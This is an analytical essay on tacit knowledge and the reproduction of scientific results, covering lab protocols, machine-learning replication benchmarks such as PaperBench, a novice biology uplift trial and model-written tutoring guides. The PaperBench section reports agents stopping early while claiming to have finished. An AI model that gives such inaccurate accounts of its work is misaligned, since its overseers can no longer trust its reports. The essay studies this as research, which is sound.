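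The software that counted cells in the microscope images caused another disagreement. At one centre it included dead cells, so high doses of two drugs seemed only to slow the cells' growth. The lead centre found that the same doses killed them. Both centres had counted cells, as instructed. Preventing the disagreement would have required foreseeing that two programs could apply the instruction "count the living cells" differently.

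Two years later, the lead centre repeated the work with new batches of everything. A new technician who had never done such an assay got results as consistent as those of the experienced scientist. Niepel and colleagues conclude that inexperienced people can do the measurement well. But the technician had trained at the centre that knew the protocol best, and robots dispensed the drugs, so this was a much easier test than giving novices only the instructions, as a later trial did. When the other centres tried again, their results agreed much better than before, though their errors were still about twice those of the lead centre and one of them was still using the ATP test.

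### Whether it was worth writing down

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray would not find much of this mysterious. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), they argued that people call knowledge tacit far too readily. Most of it could be written down, and whether anyone does so depends on the costs and benefits. They also thought that observers are easily misled, because a group may have learned a manual so thoroughly that its members no longer open or mention it. A visitor who sees no manual will then conclude that their skill was never written down.

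Their argument explains why scientists leave out details that would be useful to others. Suppose that writing a full procedure takes a laboratory *C* hours and saves each of *n* readers *s* hours. The field gains if

*ns* > *C*

but the laboratory bears the whole cost and other people get the savings. Crotty saw what follows from this when he edited a journal of biological methods. The journal offered authors a peer-reviewed publication for writing up their protocols, which would count towards their careers. Getting them to do it was "like pulling teeth", and nearly everything the journal printed was something it had commissioned. A publisher of video protocols told him that the reason was money, since funders pay for new results and not for showing others how to get them.

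The cancer project gives the argument weaker support. If the work of answering questions were what put authors off, those with long lists of questions should have been much less helpful. They were only slightly less helpful, with a correlation of −0.20 between the clarification needed and the help received. But an author whose result is about to be checked may see little benefit in answering even one question.

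Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall replied to the economists in *Why All This Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (2002). They distinguished knowledge of facts and principles, which can be written down fairly well, from knowing how to do something and knowing whom to ask. They argued that a manual can record part of a skill, but people still need skill to use it. They also denied that more codification is always an improvement. The worm researchers likewise worried that if a whole field strictly followed one set of methods, it might miss the discoveries that come from varying them.

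The worm programme fits the economists' account well in one respect. The laboratories had always differed, but they wrote the differences down only when the programme needed their results to agree. Until then, each could do its own research well without a common procedure, so writing one had almost no benefit. Calling that knowledge tacit before the programme began would have meant only that writing it down was not a priority for the laboratories.

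The breast-tissue case is more awkward for Cowan, David and Foray. Writing down a stirring speed takes a few seconds, but discovering that it mattered took a year. If they leave that year out of the cost of codification, they omit most of the cost, but including it makes their claim very hard to refute, because one can always say that somebody would have found the missing detail by spending enough.

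Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall's point is harder to test on the worms, since everyone in the programme already knew how to handle them. Somebody still had to move each animal to a fresh plate without hurting it and decide when it was dead. Lucanic and colleagues found that who did this work made no difference to the results. Either the written procedures covered everything in those tasks that affects lifespan, or the laboratories had trained their people so well that they all did the unwritten parts the same way. To find out which, someone would have to give the procedures to biologists who have never kept worms.

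## Rebuilding machine-learning results from the paper alone

Machine-learning research doesn't involve manual work like moving worms or stirring tissue. Researchers write a program, run it on data and publish the scores it reaches. If a competent reader can't get the same scores from the paper, a lack of manual skill can't be the reason. Nearly everything the computer did is already written down in the program, but the paper describes that program in a few pages, and a reader has to recover whatever the authors left out. Of all the cases, this one is closest to work that a tree like HCH could do.

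### One reader and 255 papers

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reviewed his attempts to implement 255 papers, mostly for a software library he was writing. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and he made the attempts between 2012 and 2017. He wrote all the code himself and excluded any paper whose authors he knew well or whose code he had seen before his own implementation succeeded.

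He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, with some allowances. If a paper reported a 700-fold increase in speed, for example, 300-fold was close enough. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent.

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were related to success. The table shows some of those ten, with the release of code added for comparison. Hyper-parameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how quickly the program adjusts its estimates. Pseudo-code is an outline of a program in something between English and code.

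| Feature of the paper | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raff needed one reading | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| Raff needed six or more readings | 14 of 75 | 19% |
| Hyper-parameters given | 138 of 192 | 72% |
| Hyper-parameters not given | 21 of 55 | 38% |
| Mainly experimental | 66 of 80 | 83% |
| Mainly theoretical | 31 of 84 | 37% |
| Pseudo-code almost as detailed as code | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| Pseudo-code as a terse list of steps | 23 of 57 | 40% |
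| No pseudo-code | 58 of 79 | 73% |
| Authors released their code | 92 of 136 | 68% |
| Authors did not release their code | 70 of 119 | 59% |

The number of readings had the strongest statistical link with success, but the measure is partly circular. Raff counted how often he had to read a paper before he thought his program was complete, so any paper that gave him trouble scored badly. He did worse with papers whose pseudo-code was a terse list of steps than with papers that had no pseudo-code. Readers of such a list have to keep turning to other parts of the paper, and he suspects that authors who leave it out explain the method properly in the text. The difference for released code was small enough to be chance, as expected, since he never looked at the code.

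Raff didn't record why each failure happened. From memory, he lists ambiguous notation, steps the authors left out, formulas he had to derive himself and got wrong, and missing hyper-parameters or other small details that made a big difference. The authors could have fixed any of these problems with a sentence or an equation. He rarely suspected that a result was false.

Another reader would have failed on different papers. Raff reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, but none of the six on Bayesian methods. He warns that he is not an expert in every topic he tried. Some of the methods were also well known, so he could consult lecture notes when a paper was unclear.

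With more time, he might have reproduced some of the 93 papers he failed on. His longest successful effort took four and a half years, on and off. He suggests that researchers study how long each paper takes to reproduce, as medical statisticians study how long patients survive, instead of sorting papers into reproducible and irreproducible. Readers would learn much the same from those times as from the number of attempts that Collins wanted experimenters to publish.

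### Authors who answered their email

Raff tried to reproduce 50 papers and wrote to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, or 85 per cent, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

If the replies caused the difference, that is encouraging for written instructions. Raff's correspondents helped him by email, not in person, so whatever he learned from them could be written down, and a few questions were enough to get it.

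But authors chose whether to reply to Raff, and those who did may have written clearer papers, kept better records or been more confident that their results would hold up. Raff points out that a reply may also have encouraged him to keep trying. He doesn't report what the replies contained, so readers can't check whether they supplied the missing detail.

He reproduced 139 of the 205 papers he didn't ask about, or 68 per cent. If replies had made no difference, the 26 papers whose authors replied must have been easier to reproduce than these. That would be odd, because he often wrote to ask about the kinds of gap that made papers fail. The replies therefore probably did help, but no one can work out how much from these figures. Measuring the effect would require collecting the authors' answers and then withholding half of them at random.

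### PaperBench and its rubrics

In April 2025 OpenAI turned the same task into a test for AI agents, language models that can run commands and write files without supervision. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had to write all the code from scratch, including a script to run the experiments on a clean machine. It could browse the internet but could not use the authors' own code.

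For each paper the researchers wrote a rubric, a tree that splits "the paper has been reproduced" into smaller and smaller requirements. There are 8,316 requirements at the ends of the branches, and each gets a pass or a fail. Every requirement above them gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the score of a part and *wᵢ* the importance that the rubric's writers gave it. A language model does the grading. It agreed fairly well with human graders on a separate test, with a score of 0.83 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

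The rubrics are themselves an example of factored cognition. Starace and colleagues kept dividing the requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under fifteen minutes, the same limit that Ought gave its workers. Deciding how to divide the checking was the hard part, and each rubric took several weeks of work with one of the paper's original authors. The researchers also struggled to train other people to write rubrics that were good enough, and language models couldn't write reliable ones on their own.

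Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, at 21.0 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent, and the other four models scored below 10 per cent. Much of this failure had more to do with how the agents worked than with the papers. All the models except Claude often stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. The agents had twelve hours, but the experiments they wrote ran for an average of five and a half minutes. When the researchers removed the option of stopping and told the agents to work step by step, o1's score rose to 24.4 per cent.

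Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 per cent for o1. The model was ahead at first, but it hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

This comparison favours the humans. They worked on papers they felt confident about, they could use AI assistants, and the researchers took the best of three human attempts but the average of the model's runs. Still, the best attempts by well-qualified people met less than half of the requirements. The researchers estimate a full replication takes an expert at least several days, so the humans may have run out of time.

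PaperBench is a poor measure of what papers leave out, because its makers removed most of those gaps beforehand. They dropped papers that lacked enough detail, then asked the original authors about anything unclear and gave the answers to the agents and human participants in an addendum. Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* (2026) overlooks the addendum when it describes the agents as getting nothing except the paper. The researchers also approached 42 authors to find 20 who would work with them, so the test includes only papers whose authors were willing to help.

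### Scores and successors in 2026

LLM Stats' *PaperBench* leaderboard lists only one score, 63.5 per cent, for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The leaderboard does not show whether the score comes from the full test or from a cheaper version in which the grader reads the code without running it. This could matter a lot, since o1 scored 43.4 per cent on the cheaper version. Kimi K2.5's score happens to match Raff's success rate, but he counted whole papers, while PaperBench gives credit for parts of them.

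Other developers make claims that are harder to check. Alibaba (2026) announced in August that its Qwen3.8-Max model had reproduced published experiments and found methods that outperformed the originals, but gave no PaperBench score.

Companies have also built harder tests. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models, offers PaperBench+, a set of new replication tasks written by experts. The London laboratory Inherent made Replica, a test with 310 tasks from 100 papers. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the agent gets a paper with one graph of results missing and has to rebuild the experiment behind it. Inherent's own agent, Faraday, scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Inherent ran the test itself and had trained Faraday on tasks from the same collection.

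By the autumn of 2026, agents could probably rebuild much more of a published result than they could in April 2025. The size of the improvement is unclear because the newest figures come from companies testing their own products or from a leaderboard with one entry. The human score of 41.4 per cent covers only three papers, so it can't show whether agents have overtaken people.

### A fixed graph and a stated correction

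Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, give an example of a small choice that a reader may have to look up outside the paper. PGL, a method for recommending products, links each item to the items most similar to it. The code for an earlier method, FREEDOM, builds these links once and keeps them, while the code for another, LATTICE, recomputes them during training. A reader rebuilding PGL has to choose between the two approaches. The researchers' system used fixed links, as PGL's own code does.

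The PGL team must have known which version they had used, and they could have told the reader by adding the word "fixed". In Collins's 2001 classification, the omission is mismatched salience if they thought the detail was obvious, or concealed knowledge if they had no room for it. In his later scheme, both are relational tacit knowledge. Li and colleagues don't report how much worse the other version would have performed.

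*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) measured the effect of such choices in a study of 14 astronomy papers that AI agents tried to reproduce from published data. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures for one of them in *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026). That paper had estimated the size of a structure at about 2.70 kiloparsecs, or nearly 9,000 light years. The researchers ran twelve versions of the analysis, varying how they selected objects, masked parts of the sky and corrected the parallax, the tiny apparent shift from which astronomers work out distances. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one version matched the published estimate.

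The crucial detail was a correction of 0.02 thousandths of an arcsecond to the parallax. It sounds negligible, but distance is the inverse of parallax:

distance in kiloparsecs = 1 / parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond

A star 8 kiloparsecs away has a parallax of 0.125. Adding 0.02 gives 0.145, which moves the star to 6.9 kiloparsecs.

The agents could find the correction in the paper, but they didn't recognise that it affected the result until the analysis showed that it did. This is also mismatched salience, even though the writers had included the detail. Readers of the Moscow sapphire book had the same trouble with the drawing of a crystal on a short thread. The agents needed to know why the number belonged in this calculation. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* suggests that knowing why a detail matters may be the hardest part of reproducing a paper. Of the study's 13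 papers from *Nature*, 11 had at least one ambiguity that left more than one way to proceed.

### Trial and error with the answer in view

An agent that can run a program may not need anyone to tell it the missing details, because it can guess, look at the result and guess again. Li and colleagues built PaperRepro, a system that does this with help from related papers. It first selects the cited papers whose code is most relevant and works out which parts to reuse or adapt. It then runs the resulting program and repairs it using the error messages and scores. Finally, it consults notes on practices that repeatedly helped when it reproduced other papers.

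They tested it on 40 recent papers and measured how far each rebuilt program's score *B* was from the score *A* of the authors' own program:

gap = |*A* − *B*| / max(*A*, *B*)

PaperRepro's average gap was 10 per cent. The best rival system, which used the same language model, had a gap of 35 per cent. The researchers then removed one part of PaperRepro at a time.

| Part removed | Gap, recommendation papers | Gap, time-series papers |
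|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 10% |
| Comparing the code of related papers | 22% | 25% |
| Notes from earlier reproductions | 37% | 39% |
| Selecting the relevant papers | 44% | 48% |
| Running the program and repairing it | 50% | 52% |

Trial and error made the biggest difference. Li and colleagues follow Collins in calling the knowledge it recovers "somatic", but the repairs don't involve a body and end up as lines of code. They call the shared practices "collective", a word Collins reserves for knowledge that nobody can foresee making explicit. But PaperRepro writes these practices down, and its notes even helped other language models. By Collins's definitions, most of what the system recovers is relational knowledge that nobody had yet collected.

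PaperRepro keeps repairing the program until its score is close enough to the right one. With enough adjustments, a program can reach the right score for the wrong reasons. The astronomy researchers avoided this by running all twelve versions before comparing any with the published value. Even so, if the twelve results were evenly spaced, one would fall within 3 per cent of any value in their range, so a single match would be weak evidence that the agents had understood the method.

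Raff also found that papers with more tables were easier to reproduce, while graphs made no significant difference. He suspects that tables help because they give an exact number to aim for. The resources needed for each attempt may also matter. He reproduced none of the ten papers that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. He offers other explanations, such as immature cluster software and missing details about how the authors had set up their clusters.

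When a test specifies exactly what counts as correct, agents can rebuild a program without a description of how the original works. In June 2026 The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported on MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs without access to the source code. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, even on tests the agent was not given. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks. It rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimated that the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. None of the models tested could rebuild the largest programs, and some models' training data may have included the original code.

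### Better readers or missing knowledge

These results may show that capable readers can fill the gaps in a paper from what they already know and from quick trial and error. The failures that remain may instead show that papers lack something readers can't supply for themselves.

The first reading explains the early PaperBench scores better. The 20 papers haven't changed since April 2025, so if agents now score much higher on the same test, most of the original shortfall was due to the agents, not the papers. Raff's mixed record also supports this reading, since he could fill the gaps in papers on deep learning but not in those on Bayesian methods. However, newer models may have learned the missing details from the authors' code rather than working them out from the papers. That code is online for almost all of the PaperBench papers, and Starace and colleagues warned that later models might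 learn it in training.

The second reading has little support if it means that the missing knowledge could not be written down. The gaps these researchers managed to identify were a setting, a step, a choice between two kinds of graph and the relevance of a correction. But in each of these tests, the original authors had already chosen a question worth asking and found a method that worked. Someone reproducing a paper starts with both, along with a number to check against.

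*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes two cases in which researchers at Princeton and their colleagues removed these advantages. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed these reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They also gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and left more than half of their budget for language-model calls unspent.

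Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But a lack of written advice doesn't explain how the agents handled criticism. The agents' automated reviews had already raised many of the problems that the experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

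## Trials in which a language model supplied the instructions

When researchers tested agents on machine-learning papers, people had written the instructions and a model followed them. In two trials reported in 2026, a language model supplied the advice and people new to the work tried to carry it out. Participants in one trial did hands-on work in a biology laboratory, and those in the other wrote replies to schoolchildren who had made a mistake in mathematics. A study of customer-support staff adds evidence from an ordinary workplace.

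### Eight weeks in a laboratory without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for which Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people around Boston in the summer of 2025. The participants had very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and could attempt five molecular biology tasks as many times as they liked.

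The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the ordinary internet, including textbooks, videos, and forums that they could read but not post to. The other group of 77 could also use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

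The novices received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work. They were given goals without protocols and had to work out which equipment and materials they needed. The researchers also blocked email and messaging, and the novices had nobody to telephone for help, unlike the physicists who got stuck on a TEA laser.

Active Site wanted to know whether models could help an amateur do dangerous work, so it chose three of the tasks to resemble the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used low-risk materials. The researchers decided in advance that the main measure would be how many people in each group completed all three core tasks.

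### Four people against five

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Dividing one rate by the other gives the risk ratio:

risk ratio = (4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio below 1 means the group with models did worse, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without them or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead.

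Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial team, gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and growing (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning: joining pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
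| Virus production, with a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 7% | 10% |

If success at each of the three core tasks were independent, multiplying the success rates would predict that about 1 per cent of the internet group and 2 per cent of the group with models would complete all three. The actual figures were higher, partly because participants could not start virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, and probably also because the same able people did well at every task. The main result therefore depends on a few unusually successful novices.

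The clearest sign that the models helped was in cell culture. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in their favour about 6 times in 100, which just misses the usual standard of 5. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent succeeded with models and 62.5 per cent without, a difference that meets the standard. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. However, the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one borderline result is suggestive at best.

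Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 could complete a task with the internet alone, about 14 would complete it with a language model, but the number could plausibly be as low as 7 or as high as 26. In this analysis, the probability that language models help at all is about 86 per cent. Combining the tasks is a sensible way to use scarce data, but the researchers chose this method after the trial, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

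### Getting started and getting it right

The models seem to have helped people more with starting the tasks than with finishing them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 steps and behind only at the last step of cloning. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A second analysis allowed for this by using the furthest step each person reached, and estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

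A novice who has only a goal must first learn the usual method and what it requires. A model can explain both in a few sentences. In the cloning task, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them. But the two groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate, because the models often recommended the wrong ones or got DNA sequences wrong.

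This part of the cloning task hardly involved manual skill. Participants had to choose the right items from a list, and a correct sentence would have been enough to guide them. But the text was wrong, and they didn't know enough to notice. The task in which the models helped least is therefore poor evidence that laboratory skill can't be written down.

Cell culture was the task the researchers had expected to depend on a mentor, because people have to learn to avoid contamination and to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55 per cent of the novices managed it with neither a mentor nor a model, which is evidence against the view that only personal contact can pass on such skills.

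### Learning from YouTube

Part of the explanation may be that the novices could watch videos of other people working. In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model in the group that had them. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, and a video can pass on some of it without a lab visit.

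The survey result is weaker evidence for video than it seems, because participants who preferred the models could split their answers among three companies' products, while those who preferred videos had one obvious choice, YouTube. The trial also did not compare video with text, since both groups had plenty of each. Participants who searched YouTube more were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture, but this could be chance, or keen participants may have done more of everything.

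More than half of the internet group learned cell culture without meeting anyone who already had the skill, so meeting such a person was not necessary. But we can't credit their success to text alone, because they found videos the most helpful resource. In a tree like HCH, someone would have to put into words whatever the novices had learned from the videos.

A model can also comment on photographs, which makes it a little more like a teacher at the bench. About 60 per cent of the group with models uploaded images. Neither the number of images a person uploaded nor the amount of text they exchanged with the models was clearly related to success at cell culture.

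Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had a language model came to think it was helping them less, while those without one became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the laboratory trial leaves open

Far fewer participants completed the core tasks than the researchers had expected. Pilot tests had led them to expect completion by about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the group with models. In a companion survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, subject experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted 12 and 27 per cent for the same two groups. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them. The result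 makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

The most serious gap for the question of tacit knowledge is that no group had a human teacher. If a good teacher could have taught half of the novices to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, then the internet and the models together failed to supply most of what the novices needed. If a good teacher could have taught only one in ten to do so, then the low success rates mostly reflect the difficulty of the work and the short time. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities. A group with text but no videos would also have shown how much the novices learned from watching.

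Some of the difficulty may have come from the novices' questions. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, trial co-author Luca Righetti points out that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in the trial used o3, among other models, with little effect on the main result. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the questions in such tests and already know which details to include. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer. This is the learner's side of what Collins called mismatched salience. Participants could ask the models any number of questions, but that did not remove the problem.

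The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and Righetti counts four new leading models released during the trial. He wants researchers to repeat such trials about every six months. This trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though he thinks later ones could be quicker. Active Site intends to repeat it, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models.

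Better models would probably make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences and reagents, and people may have become better at using them. It is harder to guess how much a better model would help someone who can't tell whether their cells look healthy. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate how much models help in practice. Participants had to learn to use the models during the trial, which may have hidden some of the benefit. On the other hand, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the separate stages into one project.

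### Interviewing experts or reading their replies

The models in the laboratory gave advice from their general training, but a model can also write instructions from records of particular experts at work. In the 1980s, engineers interviewed experts and turned their answers into programs with hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules. According to *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024), these programs had limited commercial success. Records of an expert's work may include things the expert does but cannot explain, which an interview would miss.

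Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared the two approaches in mathematics tutoring. They used 700 written conversations between tutors and children in the first five grades, which an earlier research team had collected. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake and an inexperienced tutor's reply. The earlier team had then asked expert teachers how they would have replied.

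In one conversation, a child was asked how many cookies Mike has left if he starts with four and eats three, and answered ten. The inexperienced tutor called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the attempt, but suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

The earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they choose a reply, and had written a three-step guide from their answers. The steps are to work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the purpose of that strategy. The guide lists about ten options for each of the last two steps.

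Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both replies to each mistake, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. The model wrote an eight-step guide, with steps such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. The researchers also had it write a guide without seeing any conversations, and a three-step guide from the conversations to match the one from the interviews.

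They then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics. Participants read one of the four guides or none, and replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness (*U*) and caring (*C*). The researchers compared it with the expert's reply to the same mistake:

gap = [(*U*expert − *U*novice) + (*C*expert − *C*novice)] / 2

| Guidance | Participants | Average gap |
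|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Written by the model without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Written by the model from conversations, three steps only | 94 | 0.46 |
| Drawn from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written by the model from conversations, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices who read the eight-step guide scored about as well as the experts. The gap between them and the experts was 0.52 points smaller than the gap for novices who read the guide from the interviews, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

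Every group, including the one without a guide, saw the same three worked examples with expert replies, so the table shows only what a guide adds to those examples. People with a guide had a further advantage because the researchers explained how two of its steps applied to the examples.

The comparison with no guidance has another weakness. The researchers recruited 100 people for each group, then excluded those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check about the steps in their guide. These exclusions removed between 6 and 15 people from each group with a guide, but only one from the group without one. Some of the guides' apparent benefit may therefore come from removing inattentive readers. This matters less when comparing the eight-step guide with the one from the interviews, because those groups lost similar numbers, 9 and 13.

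GPT-4o had written three of the guides and also scored the replies, so it might have favoured replies that followed its own advice. The researchers had a model from another company, xAI's Grok, score the replies again, and the pattern was similar. They also asked eight experienced human tutors to rate 40 replies. The tutors' rankings correlated more closely with GPT-4o's for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54). No child read the participants' replies, so we don't know whether the higher-scoring ones would have taught anyone more mathematics.

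### Advice that the experts had already given

The eight-step guide's advantage over the interviews was mostly in the score for caring, where the gap was 0.82 points smaller. For usefulness, the figures imply a difference of about 0.2, which could easily be chance. About 60 per cent of the replies in the eight-step group opened with a remark such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent in the group whose guide the model had written without conversations.

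Cho and colleagues seem to go too far in seeing their result as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell. The experts did tell their interviewers about encouragement, and the guide from those interviews lists "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student" among its options. But a novice could overlook these in the guide's long list. In the model's instructions, encouragement was the second of eight steps, and tutors were to begin their replies with it.

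A model can process hundreds of replies, identify what experts do nearly every time, and present it prominently. This improves written instructions, even if the experts could have supplied every item themselves.

The trial is weaker evidence that guides based on experts' conversations are always better. GPT-4o wrote ten versions of each guide, but the researchers showed the novices only one version of each, so the advantage may be partly due to one list being well written.

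In a separate experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o write the replies itself using different guides. The guides it had written from the conversations again did better than the one from the interviews. General tips on correcting students, from two college websites, did about as well overall as the guides from the conversations. But those guides scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher for usefulness, so they probably contained something specific to mathematics.

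Cho and colleagues repeated this experiment with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and found no significant difference between guides the models wrote with access to the conversations and guides they wrote without it. Perhaps these newer models had already learned from their training data what the conversations could teach. None of the guides written by Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, improved the replies. Giving a model expert records may therefore help most when the model is good enough to learn from them but hasn't already learned the same things in training.

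### Support staff when the tool was down

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) offers stronger evidence that people can pick up verbal skill from a model's suggestions. The study followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer, a large software firm, introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read each customer's messages and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

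On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 per cent. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

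Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the model may have learned what the best agents do and passed it on to the others. No one had to write these practices down as rules, because the model learned them from examples of good and bad conversations. This explanation fits the findings that less skilled agents gained most and that their messages became more like those of highly skilled agents.

When the assistant sometimes broke down and offered no suggestions, agents still did better than they had before getting it. The improvement was larger for agents who had used the assistant longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned something lasting from it, as an apprentice does. People who follow advice closely may also learn faster from anything, so some of this difference may come from the agents themselves.

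Over months of work, the agents saw suggestions for each problem as it came up and had no manual to study. Their English also became more fluent, particularly that of agents outside the United States. Collins would class fluency as uncognized knowledge. It seems that people can extend such an ability by imitating text, even if nobody can write down the rules behind it. The assistant did not teach the agents a language, though, since they already spoke English and were still talking to customers and colleagues.

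The arrangement still depends on experts. The best agents increasingly followed the suggestions, although this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if these agents contribute fewer solutions of their own, future versions of the model may be worse at new problems.

### What a written record leaves out

A tutor or support agent who works by chat leaves an almost complete record of their work, because the work consists of writing messages. The record omits their reasons, but a model that reads enough of it can look for patterns. Chat is therefore unusually well suited to turning an expert's behaviour into text.

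Records of manual work contain much less of the skill. A notebook from Checkhov's week in Glasgow might have recorded that he adjusted the clamp again, but not how carefully. A film would show more, but a viewer could not feel the grip on the thread. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which adds instructions to what a person sees, might help novices with skills that need demonstration.

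The laboratory trial tested whether general written advice from a model adds much to what novices can already find online. It did not test whether a model can extract manual skill from behaviour, because nobody gave the models records of skilled biologists doing the five tasks. The advice probably helped somewhat in cell culture. For the other tasks, the numbers are too small to tell whether it helped at all.

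## People and AI agents who hand over work only in writing

The novice tutors and biologists took advice from a text, but each of them did a whole task alone. Handing over half-finished work is harder, because the person writing the instructions doesn't know the answer yet. Ought tried it with human programmers in 2018, and researchers have since studied it in AI agents. Agents suit the question well because a computer can keep a complete record of what an agent read and did, which nobody could have done for the builders of the TEA laser. Researchers can give one successor the record and another a short summary, and measure how much worse the second one does.

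### Ten minutes on a stranger's program

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. Each player had ten minutes and then passed the work to someone who had seen none of it. The first player received only the problem. Later players also got a shared document of notes and the code so far. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers.

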